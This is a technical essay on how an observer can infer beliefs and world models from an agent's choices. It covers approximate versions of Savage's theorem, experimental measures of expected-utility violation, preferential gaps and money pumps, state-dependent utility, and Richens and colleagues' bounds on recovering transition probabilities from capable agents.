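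This is still some way from an error-bound version of Savage's theorem. Such a theorem would start from a ranking of all possible acts, measure how badly the ranking violates Savage's axioms, and bound its distance from the ranking that a particular probability function produces. Echenique and colleagues instead work with a finite list of purchases and assume risk aversion. Even at e = 0, many credences may fit the same list.

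### How close people come

Echenique and colleagues applied their measure to three large online experiments, one that Choi and colleagues published in 2014 and two that Carvalho published with different co-authors in 2016 and 2019. Each participant faced 25 budgets and, for each one, divided points between two accounts that were equally likely to be the one that paid out. The participants knew the odds, so the true credence in each account was 0.5. Five of the 3,724 participants made choices that fitted expected utility theory exactly.

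| Experiment | People | Median e | Most extreme credence the median e implies | Correlation between e and Afriat's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, Netherlands | 1,182 | 2.73 | 0.79 | −0.18 |
| Carvalho and colleagues, United States | 1,119 | 2.53 | 0.78 | −0.11 |
| Carvalho and Silverman, United States | 1,423 | 2.09 | 0.76 | −0.35 |

The fourth column converts e into a credence. An e of 2.73 means that, in at least one choice, the person acted as if one account were 3.73 times as likely to pay out as the other. That is a credence of about 0.79, when people had just learned that the chances were equal.

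However, e depends on each person's worst choice, and the experiment's design limits how bad a choice can look. In the 2016 data, 172 people had an e of exactly 3.5925, and all of them needed their largest correction on the same budget, where one account cost about 4.6 times as much as the other. Echenique and colleagues recalculated e after dropping each person's one or two worst choices, and the general pattern of correlations remained.

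The correlations between e and Afriat's index are negative, as they should be, since a low e and a high index both indicate consistency, but they are weak. Among people with a perfect index of 1, e varied about as much as it did in the whole sample. Many of these people had put more points into the more expensive of two equally likely accounts, which no expected utility maximiser would do. e is sensitive to that mistake, while Afriat's index is not very sensitive to it.

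Echenique and colleagues built a statistical test of how large e must be before we conclude that someone isn't maximising expected utility at all. The test treats the errors as misread prices. Under the settings least favourable to the theory, it rejected expected utility for 30% of the Dutch participants and for 11% and 21% of the two American groups. They warn that the results depend heavily on how badly people are assumed to misread prices. If we allow large enough misreadings, almost anyone passes, so these modest rejection rates are weak evidence that most people have roughly the right beliefs.

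Some philosophers have hoped to rescue the use of representation theorems in psychology by arguing that people's preferences roughly satisfy the axioms, so the fitted probabilities are roughly their credences. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reply that this claim is trivially true if "roughly" is loose enough. They think it is interesting only if no equally general theory fits better, and several do, including cumulative prospect theory, in which people give distorted weights to probabilities. They also point out that many of us would drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries but not on a $2,295 computer. A measure like e meets the objection about looseness by quantifying how rough the fit is, but the objection about rival theories remains, because if the errors follow a pattern, we need a theory that predicts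 it.

### A ranking that fits no probability

Savage's axioms require a great many comparisons. In 1949 de Finetti proposed a shorter list of conditions for rankings of events by how likely they seem. The ranking must be complete and transitive. It must place certain events above uncertain ones, and uncertain ones above impossible ones. Adding the same event to both sides of a comparison must not change the result, provided the added event is incompatible with both. De Finetti conjectured that any such ranking of finitely many events agrees with some probability function.

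Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg refuted him in 1959. Snow (2005), in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*, sets out their counterexample, which has five basic possibilities, a to e. Their ranking meets all of de Finetti's conditions and contains these four comparisons:

- "a or c or d" is likelier than "b or e"
- "a or e" is likelier than "c or d"
- "b or c" is likelier than "a or d"
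- d is likelier than "a or c"

If a probability function agreed with all four, the probabilities on the left would add up to more than those on the right. But a, c and d each appear twice on the left and twice on the right, and b and e appear once on each side. The two totals are equal, so no such function exists.

A ranking like this can come very close to fitting a probability function. Suppose a to e have probabilities 0.04, 0.08, 0.21, 0.25 and 0.42. The two sides of the first comparison then both come to 0.50, and those of the others to 0.46, 0.29 and 0.25. We can rank every event by these probabilities and use the four comparisons to break the ties. The only ties are these four and the ones we get by adding the same event to both sides, so the resulting ranking meets de Finetti's conditions. No probability function fits it exactly, but it never puts a less probable event above a more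 probable one. An observer who tolerated even a tiny error would attribute these probabilities to the agent. The counterexample refutes the exact theorem, but in this instance an approximate version still holds almost unchanged. This doesn't guarantee that every ranking of this type is so close to a probability function.

The agent also loses little in practice. Suppose it picks one event from each of the four pairs and receives a dollar for each pick that occurs. It believes its four picks have better prospects than the four events it passed over. Snow observes that the two sets will pay the same whatever happens. He calls this less dramatic than a Dutch book, but if the agent would pay a cent to swap each event it passed over for the one it picked, it would spend four cents and gain nothing.

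Dana Scott showed in 1964 that this is the only obstacle. A ranking of finitely many events agrees with a probability function unless some collection of its comparisons, at least one of them strict, has every basic possibility appearing equally often on both sides. According to Conder and Slinko (2004), Savage avoided the problem by assuming an infinite set of states that can be divided evenly into any number of events. He proved that a probability function exists in that case, whereas they note that de Finetti's conditions can fail to give one for any finite set of five or more states. The lottery tickets that the walker compared with rain in the first section helped in the same way, by supplying comparisons that the weather alone doesn't.

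### Preferences with gaps

Completeness, the requirement that an agent be able to compare any two options, is the axiom whose loss matters most for belief. An agent that prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them or have a preferential gap. If it is indifferent, any small improvement to one option will make it prefer that option, whereas an agent with a preferential gap may still have no preference. For example, someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album probably still can't choose when the egg comes with a dollar.

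Gaps appear naturally when an agent has no precise credence. Suppose the walker has so little evidence about the weather that she will say only that the chance of rain is between 0.2 and 0.5. A common model represents her by the set of all probabilities in that range, and has her prefer one act to another exactly when it is better under all of them. Leaving the umbrella has expected utility 1 − p, which runs from 0.5 to 0.8. She therefore prefers to take any umbrella worth more than 0.8 and to leave any worth less than 0.5. She has no preference about whether to take the original umbrella, worth 0.6, and raising its value to 0.65 doesn't give her one.

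This failure can also be measured, because the range of umbrella values over which she has no preference is exactly as wide as her range of probabilities. If that range of values ran only from 0.68 to 0.72, an observer could assign her a credence in rain of 0.3 and be wrong by at most 0.02. An agent therefore nearly has a single credence when the gaps in its preferences are narrow, but not when they are wide, even if it is otherwise consistent.

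Such an agent isn't open to a Dutch book either. The walker will buy a $1 bet on rain for 20 cents or less, and will sell one only for 50 cents or more. The Dutch book theorem assumes that an agent will buy and sell a bet at the same price, so it doesn't apply to the walker.

### Does avoiding exploitation require expected utility?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem shows that an agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue a strategy that is worse, by its own lights, than another it could have followed. Writers on AI safety have often claimed that coherence theorems show this. If they did, we could expect any sufficiently capable agent to have probabilistic as-if beliefs, because it would have learned to avoid such strategies.

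He argues largely from the content of the theorems that people cite. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage do not involve losses or exploitation. The Dutch book theorem does, but it constrains credences, not preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. Under this theorem, a policy for choosing actions in response to observations maximises expected utility under a probability distribution that gives every circumstance some weight if and only if no other policy does at least as well in every circumstance and better in some. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

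The usual attempt to justify completeness by an argument from exploitation is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent with less than it started with. Suppose the walker, whose range of probabilities is still 0.2 to 0.5, has a little cash and plans to leave her umbrella at home. Someone offers to swap this plan and the cash for taking the umbrella. She has no preference between the two, so she may accept. The same person then offers to let her leave the umbrella after all, but without the cash. Again she has no preference, so she may accept, which would return her to her original plan without her money.

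Thornley points out that nothing forces her to accept. She can adopt the rule "never choose anything worse than an option I have already turned down". Once she has given up the plan with the cash, she refuses the same plan without it. He shows that an agent with this rule is safe from every money pump for completeness, and that the rule never makes the agent act against a preference. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices.

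Critics of Thornley's argument reply that coherence theorems are easy to produce. If an agent has a price for moving from any situation to any other, and those prices lead it round in a circle, like Arbital's taxi passenger, it will lose money. An agent that can't be money-pumped therefore has no such cycles. Thornley accepts this theorem but notes that ruling out cycles falls far short of establishing expected utility maximization, and the assumption that the agent has a price for every move already rules out gaps in its preferences.

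The critics also say that Thornley has attacked a loose English summary, not a mathematical mistake. They argue that nobody lists every condition when describing a theorem informally, and that the complete class theorem does deliver expected utility if preferences are complete and transitive. They add that people had questioned long before whether an AI system must have preferences about everything. Thornley answers that writers who understood this could easily have mentioned completeness and would not have cited theorems that don't bear on the question.

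By the end of this exchange, the two sides agree on almost all of the mathematics. Both accept that completeness needs some justification other than the threat of exploitation. This is a substantial concession about belief, because avoiding sure losses may push an agent towards a set of probabilities but gives it no reason to narrow that set to one.

To follow the safe policy, an agent must remember what it has turned down and foresee the trades ahead, and an agent short of memory or computation may be unable to do either. Thornley would blame any resulting loss on the agent's ignorance or poor reasoning, not on its preferences. That is a fair point about rationality, but it is less reassuring as a prediction about training. A training process that penalises losses does so whatever their cause, and closing the gaps in the agent's preferences is one way to stop them.

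### The same choices, two beliefs

Suppose now that an agent has no gaps, makes no mistakes and satisfies every axiom. Its choices still may not settle what it believes.

Let the walker value x dollars at u(x), and let an observer watch her choose among hundreds of packages, each of which pays x dollars if it rains and y if it stays dry. All of her choices maximise

0.3 u(x) + 0.7 u(y).

The obvious reading is that her credence in rain is 0.3. But perhaps her credence is 0.5, and money is worth less to her on wet days because the places where she likes to spend it are closed. If she counts money at 0.6 of its usual value when it rains and at 1.4 when it doesn't, her choices maximise

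0.5 × 0.6 u(x) + 0.5 × 1.4 u(y),

which is the same expression. The two descriptions agree about every choice she could ever make among these packages.

Watching her learn doesn't distinguish the two descriptions. Suppose the barometer falls, which is three times as likely before rain as before dry weather. On the first description, her odds of rain go from 3:7 to 9:7. On the second, they go from 1:1 to 3:1, and multiplying by the relative value of a rainy dollar, 0.6/1.4, gives 9:7 again. Paying her for accurate forecasts fails for the same reason. If she believes 0.5 but values dollars less on wet days, she will report 0.3 when paid in dollars.

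Savage's theorem returns a unique answer, 0.3, because it represents the agent with state-independent utilities, meaning that a prize is worth the same in every state. Meacham and Weisberg note that an agent whose utilities depend on the state can satisfy the axioms and still have degrees of belief that differ from the probabilities the theorem assigns. The uniqueness comes from the form of the representation, and the agent's choices don't confirm that this form is right.

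Lyle Zynda raised another difficulty in 2000. Even if we set state-dependent utility aside, probability functions aren't the only functions that fit a set of preferences. Meacham and Weisberg give the example of replacing each credence p with 1/(1 − p) − 2. This turns 0.3 into about −0.57, 0.5 into 0 and 0.9 into 8, so the new numbers satisfy none of the probability axioms. But they keep propositions in the same order, and with a suitably altered decision rule they lead to the same choices. For example, taking an umbrella when the new number for rain is above −1/3 is equivalent to taking it when the credence in rain is above 0.4.

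Zynda concluded that only the features shared by all the fitting functions are real. The walker really does think dry weather more likely than rain, but how much more likely is an artefact of the scale. Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up too much. We could no longer say that one person is more confident of something than another. Nor could we explain why someone asked to stake a prize on one of two claims answers instantly when the choice is between 2 + 2 = 4 and George W. Bush being an alien, but hesitates when it is between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. The obvious explanation is that the person's credences are far apart in the first case and close together in the second.

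State-dependent utility makes even Zynda's fallback position seem too strong. The walker thinks rain is less likely than dry weather under one description, and equally likely under the other. So her choices among the packages don't establish even which event, if either, she thinks more likely.

A further possibility is that the walker's credence is 0.5 and money is worth the same to her in all weathers, but she plans badly. When she weighs up a package, she gives what happens in the rain only 3/7 of the weight she gives to what happens in the dry. Her choices are again the same. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann argue that once an observer allows for mistakes, different combinations of preferences and planning errors can explain the same choices, and favouring the simpler explanation is not enough to choose between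 them. At the extreme, someone who wants to stay dry and always picks the best way of doing it behaves exactly like someone who wants to get wet and always picks the worst way of doing it.

The fit between choices and probabilities also does not show that anything in the agent's mind uses those probabilities to produce the choices. Meacham and Weisberg imagine that Sherlock Holmes, after a blow to the head, acquires the credences and desires of his enemy Moriarty while his preferences stay the same. He now wants Irene Adler in danger and believes that a certain plan will endanger her, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Applied to his preferences, the theorem still yields his old beliefs. Meacham and Weisberg reply to anyone who doubts that such a mind is possible that the doubt rests on a psychological assumption the theorem does not contain.

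Choices are still useful evidence despite these objections, because an observer usually knows something about what an agent wants and how it plans. Suppose we are confident that a rainy dollar is worth between half and twice as much to the walker as a dry one. Her choices imply odds of 3:7 if the two are worth the same, so her real odds lie between 3:14 and 6:7, which puts her credence in rain between 0.18 and 0.46. If she might also overweight or underweight rain by a factor of two when she plans, the range widens to between 0.10 and 0.63. Each allowance multiplies the uncertainty in the odds, and a few modest ones are enough to leave an observer unsure whether she expects rain.

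## Agents that nearly achieve many goals

An observer who knows neither what the walker wants nor how well she plans can't infer her beliefs from her choices. The main theorem of Richens and colleagues removes most of this uncertainty by assuming that the observer sets the agent's goal and that the agent's performance in the real environment is close to the best possible. The observer can then use the agent's choices to estimate the probabilities that govern the environment, and can calculate how accurate those estimates are.

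### What the theorem assumes

The environment is a Markov decision process without the rewards. It has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities don't change over time. The agent can reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions, so nothing is irreversible. The agent sees the full state and never chooses at random.

The simplest goals specify a set of acceptable states or actions and a time, which is "now", "at the next step" or "eventually" (with no deadline). A sequential goal is a list of these simple goals that the agent must achieve in order, and its depth is the length of the list. A composite goal joins several sequential goals with "or", and its depth is that of the longest one.

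Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a broken machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The repair takes many steps, and each has to work. A good robot has to judge which option is more likely to succeed.

The agent must have a failure rate of at most δ, relative to the best policy, on every composite goal of depth n or less. This condition is demanding because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, as Cifuentes notes in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026).

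Now let P be the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The theorem states that an observer can compute an estimate P̂ from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

This holds for every combination of state, action and next state, so together the estimates form a world model. The theorem shows that the policy encodes this model but, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

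### Reading the first action as a bet

The proof is a procedure for finding P. Suppose the commuter takes the eight o'clock bus from home, and P is the probability that she gets to work on time. An observer gives her the following goal for the next 25 times she takes the bus:

- either raise her umbrella now, and then be on time at most k times
- or tap her umbrella on the ground now, and then be on time more than k times.

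By raising or tapping her umbrella, she only shows which half of the goal she is going for. After that, she controls only how she gets home between rides, which can't affect her chances, because she has to take the same bus from the same state 25 times and P is the same each time.

To prove that no policy can do better, Richens and colleagues imagine an extra action that takes the agent straight back to the starting state. Adding an action can't lower the best achievable probability of success. With this one, the number of successes follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 25 tosses of a biased coin. But the agent can do equally well without the extra action. Every state has some route back to the starting state, and there is no deadline, so the agent can keep trying until it gets there.

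Her first action is therefore a bet on how many times she will be on time. The bet "at most k" is poor when k is 0, unless the bus is nearly always late, but certain to win when k is 25. The observer increases k by one at a time and notes the first value at which she raises her umbrella. For a perfect agent, that value is the median number of successes, which is within 1 of 25P, so dividing it by 25 gives P to within 0.04.

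An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late. Write m for the number of tries and X for the number of successes. If the agent first chooses "at most k" at some value k, its failure rate guarantees that

Pr(X ≤ k) ≥ (1 − δ) Pr(X > k).

At k − 1 it chose the other option, so we also know that

Pr(X ≥ k) ≥ (1 − δ) Pr(X < k).

The two probabilities in each line add up to 1, so Pr(X ≤ k) and Pr(X ≥ k) are both at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). This bound is 0.5 for a perfect agent, 0.47 when δ is 0.1, and 0.09 when δ is 0.9. The switching point therefore can't be far out in either tail of the distribution.

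Chebyshev's one-sided inequality turns this into a distance. The chance that a random quantity is at least t standard deviations above its mean is at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same is true below the mean. So 1/(1 + t²) must be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), which means that t² is at most 1/(1 − δ). The standard deviation of X is √(mP(1 − P)), so the switching point is within √(mP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)) of the mean, mP. Dividing by m gives

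|P̂ − P| ≤ √( P(1 − P) / (m(1 − δ)) ).

Each try involves two sub-goals, taking the bus from home and getting the required result. The opening signal adds one more, so m tries give a depth of n = 2m + 1. Substituting this gives the theorem. The proof and several later papers use n for the number of tries, so their formulas can't be compared directly with this one.

The table shows the bound for P = 0.5. The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the largest error an agent with that failure rate could actually cause, calculated directly from the binomial probabilities.

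| Depth n | Tries m | Failure rate δ | Bound on the error | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 25 | 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.02 |
| 51 | 25 | 0.9 | 0.316 | 0.14 |
| 501 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.004 |
| 501 | 250 | 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.044 |

Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of what is possible (δ = 0.9) reveals something, because it must still avoid the worse side of a very lopsided bet. With 25 tries and P = 0.5, for example, "at most 8" has a 5% chance of winning and "more than 8" has a 95% chance. An agent that chose "at most 8" would have about 6% of the best available chance, which is below the 10% that δ = 0.9 requires. With more tries, more of the bets become this lopsided. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 needs nine times as many tries as one with a failure rate of 0.1 to get the same bound.

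The agent only needs to be good at the m goals that the proof uses for each transition. Recovering the whole model takes on the order of n|A||S|² goals, where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states (*What Capable Agents Must Know*, 2026). The observer can also save time by using binary search to find the switch instead of trying every k. For 250 tries, this takes about 8 questions per transition.

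### When the agent is nearly perfect

The general bound is much too loose for good agents. When δ is 0, it still shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, even though a perfect agent's switching point gives P to within 1/m. The bound is loose because it uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution and so doesn't depend on the binomial's shape.

For small δ and large n, Richens and colleagues replace it with the Berry–Esseen theorem, which limits how far a binomial distribution can be from a normal one. The error then scales as

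O(δ/√n) + O(1/n),

meaning that one part shrinks in proportion to δ/√n and the other in proportion to 1/n. The first part comes from the agent's mistakes. When δ is small, (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) is about 1/2 − δ/4, so the agent can switch only where the two bets are almost equally good. The number of successes in that range grows in proportion to δ√m, and dividing by m gives δ/√m. The second part arises because the switching point is a whole number and because the normal distribution is only an approximation.

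In terms of tries, their formula is roughly

δ√( πP(1 − P)/(8m) ) + 3/m.

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 250 tries, this bound is 0.014, less than half the general bound of 0.033. For 25 tries it is 0.127, which is worse than the general bound of 0.105. The sharper scaling therefore helps only when the goals are deep enough and the agent is still nearly optimal at that depth.

### When failures accumulate

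Richens and colleagues point out that, for any δ below 1, an observer can get an arbitrarily accurate model by making n large enough. This is true if δ stays fixed as n grows. But most real agents have more chances to fail on longer tasks.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that some agents can't keep their failure rate δ fixed as goals get deeper. Their result covers any deterministic agent that responds only to the current state and the goal, and that falls short of the best policy on at least one goal. Suppose the agent achieves that goal with 99% of the best possible probability. If it must achieve the goal n times, returning to the start each time, its probability of success is at most 0.99ⁿ of the best possible. That is at most 37% after 100 repetitions and less than 10% after 230. For any failure rate below 1, there is a depth at which the agent exceeds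 it.

We can combine this kind of decay with the theorem's bound, although neither paper does so. Suppose that relative success on goals of depth n is e^(−λn), so that each extra sub-goal costs the agent a fraction of about λ of the success it has left. Replacing 1 − δ with e^(−λn) gives a bound of

√( 2P(1 − P) e^(λn) / (n − 1) ).

As goals get deeper, the n − 1 in the denominator lowers the error bound, while e^(λn) raises it. The bound is smallest at n = 1 + 1/λ, where it is about √(2eλP(1 − P)). The next table shows the figures for λ = 0.01 and P = 0.5.

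| Depth n | Success relative to the optimum | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 81% | 0.18 |
| 51 | 60% | 0.13 |
| 101 | 36% | 0.12 |
| 201 | 13% | 0.14 |
| 501 | 0.7% | 0.39 |

Deeper goals don't improve the guaranteed error bound of 0.12, and they can't worsen it because an observer can always ignore them. Halving the bound requires an agent whose success decays a quarter as fast. A bound of 0.01 requires an agent that loses no more than about one part in 14,000 of its relative success per sub-goal.

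Calculating the binomial probabilities directly, instead of using Chebyshev's inequality, gives smaller errors, but the largest possible error still grows with depth, from 0.04 at n = 101 to about 0.08 at n = 501. Chebyshev's inequality is therefore only part of the reason for the limit.

The decay limits the guarantee, but the actual error may be much smaller. Suppose the commuter always makes the better bet but has a small chance of getting hopelessly lost on each trip home. Her success falls steadily with depth, yet she still switches at exactly the right point, because getting lost hurts both bets equally. An observer who knows only her overall success rate can't rule out that she fails because she bets badly. Measuring the two kinds of failure separately would give a better guarantee.

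### Rare outcomes

In the earlier example, the walker in a dry place could have very bad credences about what happens in a storm because storms were so unlikely. Rare conditions are less of a problem here because the observer can tell the agent to go to the state in question and try the action there as many times as necessary, however seldom the agent would otherwise visit it.

The error can be larger relative to P when the outcome is rare, because the bound shrinks more slowly than P as P approaches 0. If P is 0.01, δ is 0.1 and n is 51, the bound is 0.021, more than twice P.

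The procedure may then miss the outcome completely. Suppose the bus breaks down on 1% of journeys. With 25 tries, the chance of no breakdown is 78%, so even a perfect agent bets on "at most 0" and the observer estimates the breakdown rate as 0. The same happens with up to 68 tries, which is a depth of 137. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 may keep betting on no breakdowns up to 238 tries. Its behaviour on these goals would be acceptable whether breakdowns were rare or impossible.

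Richens and colleagues conclude that agents that are imperfect, or that can handle only goals of limited depth, need not learn some low-probability transitions. They say this fits the intuition that such agents need only a sparse model of the more common events. But a loose bound on one procedure doesn't prove that the agent can do without knowing those transitions, because the agent must also be good at goals that the procedure never uses.

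For example, suppose the commuter also has a fair coin. The observer could ask her either to raise her umbrella and have the bus break down on the next journey, or to tap her umbrella and toss seven heads in a row. The probability of a breakdown is 0.01, and that of seven heads is about 0.008. With a failure rate of 0.1, she must choose the breakdown, and if breakdowns were impossible, she would have to choose the coin. This goal has a depth of only 15. Because the failure rate is relative to the best achievable probability, the agent has to choose well even when every option is unlikely to succeed. Her beliefs about sufficiently rare outcomes can still be inaccurate, but how rare those outcomes must be depends on what else the environment offers for comparison.

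### Agents that look one step ahead

When n is 1, the bound is infinite. Richens and colleagues show with a second theorem that one kind of short-sighted agent reveals almost nothing about its environment, so the infinite bound is not just a weakness of the proof. They call an agent myopic if it is good only at goals it must achieve immediately after its first action. Even if a myopic agent is optimal at all of these goals, its policy can't be used to bound any single transition probability.

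To be optimal, the agent needs only a list of the best action for each state and each set of acceptable next states. If every action in an environment has the same effect, all actions are equally good, so any list is correct and each transition probability could be anything from 0 to 1. The observer can't rule out such an environment, so no procedure can narrow down any of the probabilities from the list.

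The observer can still learn from the list how the actions compare, but not how likely each one is to achieve the goal. If the commuter takes her umbrella when her goal is to arrive dry, the observer learns that she is at least as likely to arrive dry with it as without it, but both probabilities could be close to 0 or close to 1.

The walker's decisions revealed the true chance of a dry day, even though each concerned a single walk, because her umbrellas had finely graded utilities. These gave the observer a scale on which to measure the probability. Savage's lottery tickets provided the same kind of scale. The goals in Richens and colleagues' theorems are all or nothing, so the scale has to come from repetition instead. A goal such as "at most 12 times out of 25" lets the observer measure the probability more finely than any goal about a single bus journey.

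The observer in the second theorem can't learn the probability because the agent has both a one-step horizon and all-or-nothing goals. A myopic agent can still reveal a probability if it chooses nearly optimally between graded payoffs.

### Recovering a model from agents that sometimes fail completely

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on simulated agents. Their environment had 20 states and 5 actions. Each action in each state had at most 5 possible results, with randomly generated probabilities. The agents learned about the environment by moving at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps. For each length of training, they trained 10 agents on different random experience and averaged the results.

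They used a simpler procedure with weaker guarantees, which compares a fixed run of the more likely outcome with longer and longer runs of the other. If P is 0.8, for example, ten successes in a row have a probability of 0.11. One failure is more likely (0.2), but two in a row are less likely (0.04). A perfect agent therefore switches to the ten successes when the alternative is two failures. The procedure places this switch at 1.5 failures, and solving P¹⁰ = (1 − P)^1.5 gives an estimate of 0.79 for P.

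However long they trained, and at every depth, the agents failed completely on some goals. Their worst-case failure rate was therefore 1, and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate models. These are some of the average errors:

| Depth setting | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
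| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Richens and colleagues also calculated the greatest depth n at which each group of agents kept its average regret to 0.04 or less. The average error fell in proportion to n^(−1/2). This is the same rate as in the theorem's general bound, although the theorem is about worst cases and the experiment measured averages.

The depth in that result measures how capable the agents were. As the table shows, asking a given agent deeper questions soon stops reducing the error. But training the agents on twenty times as much experience cut the error by a factor of 5 at the greatest depth, close to the factor of 4.5 we would expect if the error came from estimating probabilities from a limited sample. So most of the error that remains at high depth probably comes from the agents' own ignorance, which the procedure accurately reproduces.

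The agents were also model-based. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with the estimates, so each had a model by design. The procedure had no access to that model and used only the agent's choices. The experiment is good evidence that an observer can recover a model from choices even when the agent violates the theorem's assumptions. It doesn't test whether an agent built without a model would acquire one by becoming competent.

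### Nearly optimal by its own model

So far, the procedure recovers the real environment, and the theorem assumes nothing about what the agent believes. Richens and colleagues also describe a subjective variant. Suppose the agent has its own world model M and a policy that is nearly optimal according to M. That is, for every goal of depth n or less, M assigns the agent's policy a probability of success at least (1 − δ) times the highest it assigns to any policy. The same proof then applies with M in place of the real environment, and the procedure recovers M to within the same error bound. A failure rate above zero could now represent an agent that plans imperfectly with its model.

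Suppose the commuter believes she gets to work on time 90% of the time, but the true figure is 50%. With 25 tries, she will switch at k = 23, and the observer's estimate will be 0.92, which is close to her belief and far from the truth. When k is 22, she bets on being on time more than 22 times, which has a real probability of about 1 in 100,000. She makes no mistakes by her own model, even though she does terribly with the real bus.

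The same calculation therefore gives us information about the world if we assume the agent does well in the world, and about the agent's model if we assume it does well by that model. The agent's choices alone don't show which assumption is true, but anyone who knows the real probabilities can check the first.

The second is much harder to check, because a bad policy can look good under a false model. Lu and colleagues state a theorem claiming that if an agent's failure rate is above some level on a whole set of goals, we can construct a different model under which the same policy performs well on all of them. This is clearly possible when the failures come from bad bets, as the commuter's do. It can't be true of every failure, because an agent that taps its umbrella when its goal is simply to raise it has failed under any model.

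Of the results covered so far, the subjective variant comes closest to an approximate version of Savage's theorem. We can calculate how much error a given inconsistency between the agent's choices and its beliefs causes in the beliefs we attribute to it. In some ways the variant also requires less than Savage did. The agent doesn't need to rank all possible acts, because a policy specifies only the action the agent would take, and it can fall short of its own standards by a fraction δ. The observer sets the goals, which also rules out the trade-off between beliefs and values that made the walker's credence ambiguous.

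Savage starts with preferences and proves that some probability function fits them, whereas the subjective variant assumes that the agent has a model and proves that an observer can find it. A representation theorem normally shows that a representation exists and that it is unique, and the variant provides an approximate version of the uniqueness part. If two models both make the agent nearly optimal, each must be close to the estimate that the observer computes from the agent's choices, and therefore close to the other.

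The variant has nothing to replace the first part. Suppose an agent with 25 tries chooses "at most 3" when k is 3 but "more than 20" when k is 20. The first choice makes sense only if P is low and the second only if P is high, so no value of P makes both reasonable, even with a failure rate of 0.9. To rule out such agents without assuming a model, we would need a condition on the choices themselves, which Savage's axioms provide in the exact theorem.

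## Weaker assumptions: average, randomised and uneven competence

Richens and colleagues' theorem requires an agent that never chooses at random and that stays within a set failure rate on every goal up to some depth. Three papers from 2026 weaken these conditions but keep the method of making the agent choose between two bets.

From here on, n is the number of tries at a transition, as in the new papers, except in the 2025 bound, where n is still the depth of the goal.

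### What a wrong bet costs

Suppose the commuter makes some of her decisions at random. Offered two bets, L and R, she takes L with probability q and R otherwise. If L succeeds with probability u_L and R with probability u_R, her overall chance of success is

V = q u_L + (1 − q) u_R.

The best policy always takes the better bet. Say that this is L, and write w for 1 − q, the probability that she takes the wrong one. Then V = u_L − w(u_L − u_R), and her regret, as a fraction of the best possible result, is

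δ = 1 − V/u_L = w (u_L − u_R)/u_L.

The central lemma of Aran Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* is that regret equals the probability of choosing the wrong bet times the gap between the two bets, measured as a fraction of the better one.

The bets "at most k" and "more than k" have probabilities that add up to 1. If the better one succeeds with probability 1/2 + g, the other succeeds with probability 1/2 − g, and the formula becomes

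δ = w × 4g/(1 + 2g).

For example, suppose the bets succeed with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, and she takes the wrong one 30% of the time. She succeeds with probability 0.6 instead of 0.75, which is a regret of 0.2. But if the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, she can take the wrong bet every time and her regret is only about 0.04. An observer who knows that her regret is low can therefore infer a lot about her choices between lopsided bets, but almost nothing about her choices between nearly even ones.

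To separate the two cases, Nayebi picks a cut-off γ between 0 and 1/2. Whenever g is at least γ, the lemma gives

w ≤ δ/c(γ), where c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ).

### Good on average

Nayebi's first theorem replaces the worst case with an average. The observer asks about every transition and every k from 0 to n, and the agent's regret, averaged equally over all these goals, must be at most δ̄. The agent can fail completely on some goals.

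To estimate P for one transition, the observer adds up the agent's probabilities of choosing "more than k", subtracts 1/2 and divides by n. The sum equals the median number of successes if the agent is perfect, and otherwise differs from it by at most the sum of w over all values of k.

The proof bounds that sum in two parts. Near the median the bets are almost even, so regret can't restrain the agent, and the proof assumes that it is wrong every time. Chebyshev's inequality limits how many such values of k there can be. Any k that is at least t_γ standard deviations from the mean gives a bet with g of at least γ, where

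t_γ = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)).

So at most 2t_γ√(nP(1 − P)) + 2 values of k are nearly even. For the others, the lemma limits the wrong bets to the total regret divided by c(γ). Dividing by n, averaging over transitions and using the fact that √(P(1 − P)) is never more than 1/2, we get

average |P̂ − P| ≤ t_γ/√n + δ̄/c(γ) + O(1/n).

With γ = 0.25, t_γ is 1.73 and c(γ) is 0.67. For n = 50 and δ̄ = 0.1, the first two terms are 0.245 and 0.15, which sum to about 0.40. With the constants from the proof, the last term is about 0.07. Changing γ can lower the sum of the first two terms only to 0.39.

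The bound is loose partly because it uses Chebyshev's inequality, as Nayebi acknowledges. When P is 0.5 and n is 50, the inequality allows for 14 nearly even values of k, but the binomial probabilities give only 4.

The weaker assumption also gives only an average bound, so even with better arithmetic it would guarantee nothing about any particular transition. The commuter could be exactly right about four-fifths of her transitions and off by 0.5 on the rest, and her average regret would still be only about 0.1.

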